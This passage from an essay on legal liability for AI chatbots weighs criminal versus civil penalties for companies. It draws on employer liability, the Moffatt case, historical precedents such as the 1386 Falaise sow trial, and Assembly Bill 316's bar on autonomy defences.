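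Sheppard herself raises the difficulty of whom to punish and how. The most obvious option is to fine the company, and American courts already convict companies of crimes that employees commit on the job for the company's benefit. But an employee can have a guilty mind. If a chatbot has only the equivalent of one, and no manager was reckless, a conviction condemns the company for a fault that may be no one's. A civil penalty for releasing a dangerous product could be just as large without implying such a fault. Sheppard also worries that prosecutions would hold back responsible developers and help less ethical rivals abroad, but the same objection applies to almost any costly regulation.

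### Legal status and moral standing

When an employer pays for a crash that its driver caused, the driver may still have done something wrong. The law makes employers pay because they profit from the driving, can insure against accidents and can train their staff. Courts have similar reasons to make AI companies pay for what their chatbots do. *Moffatt* is therefore compatible with a chatbot bearing some moral responsibility or none.

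Lawmakers have often separated legal status from moral agency. American slave codes treated people as property but punished them for crimes. In 1386, a court in Falaise, France, had a sow executed for killing a child, although the sow could not have understood the charge. No plaintiff has needed to prove that a chatbot understood or intended anything, so judges have not had to decide whether chatbots can. Even if a plaintiff did prove it, Assembly Bill 316 would prevent the company from using the chatbot's autonomy as a defence.
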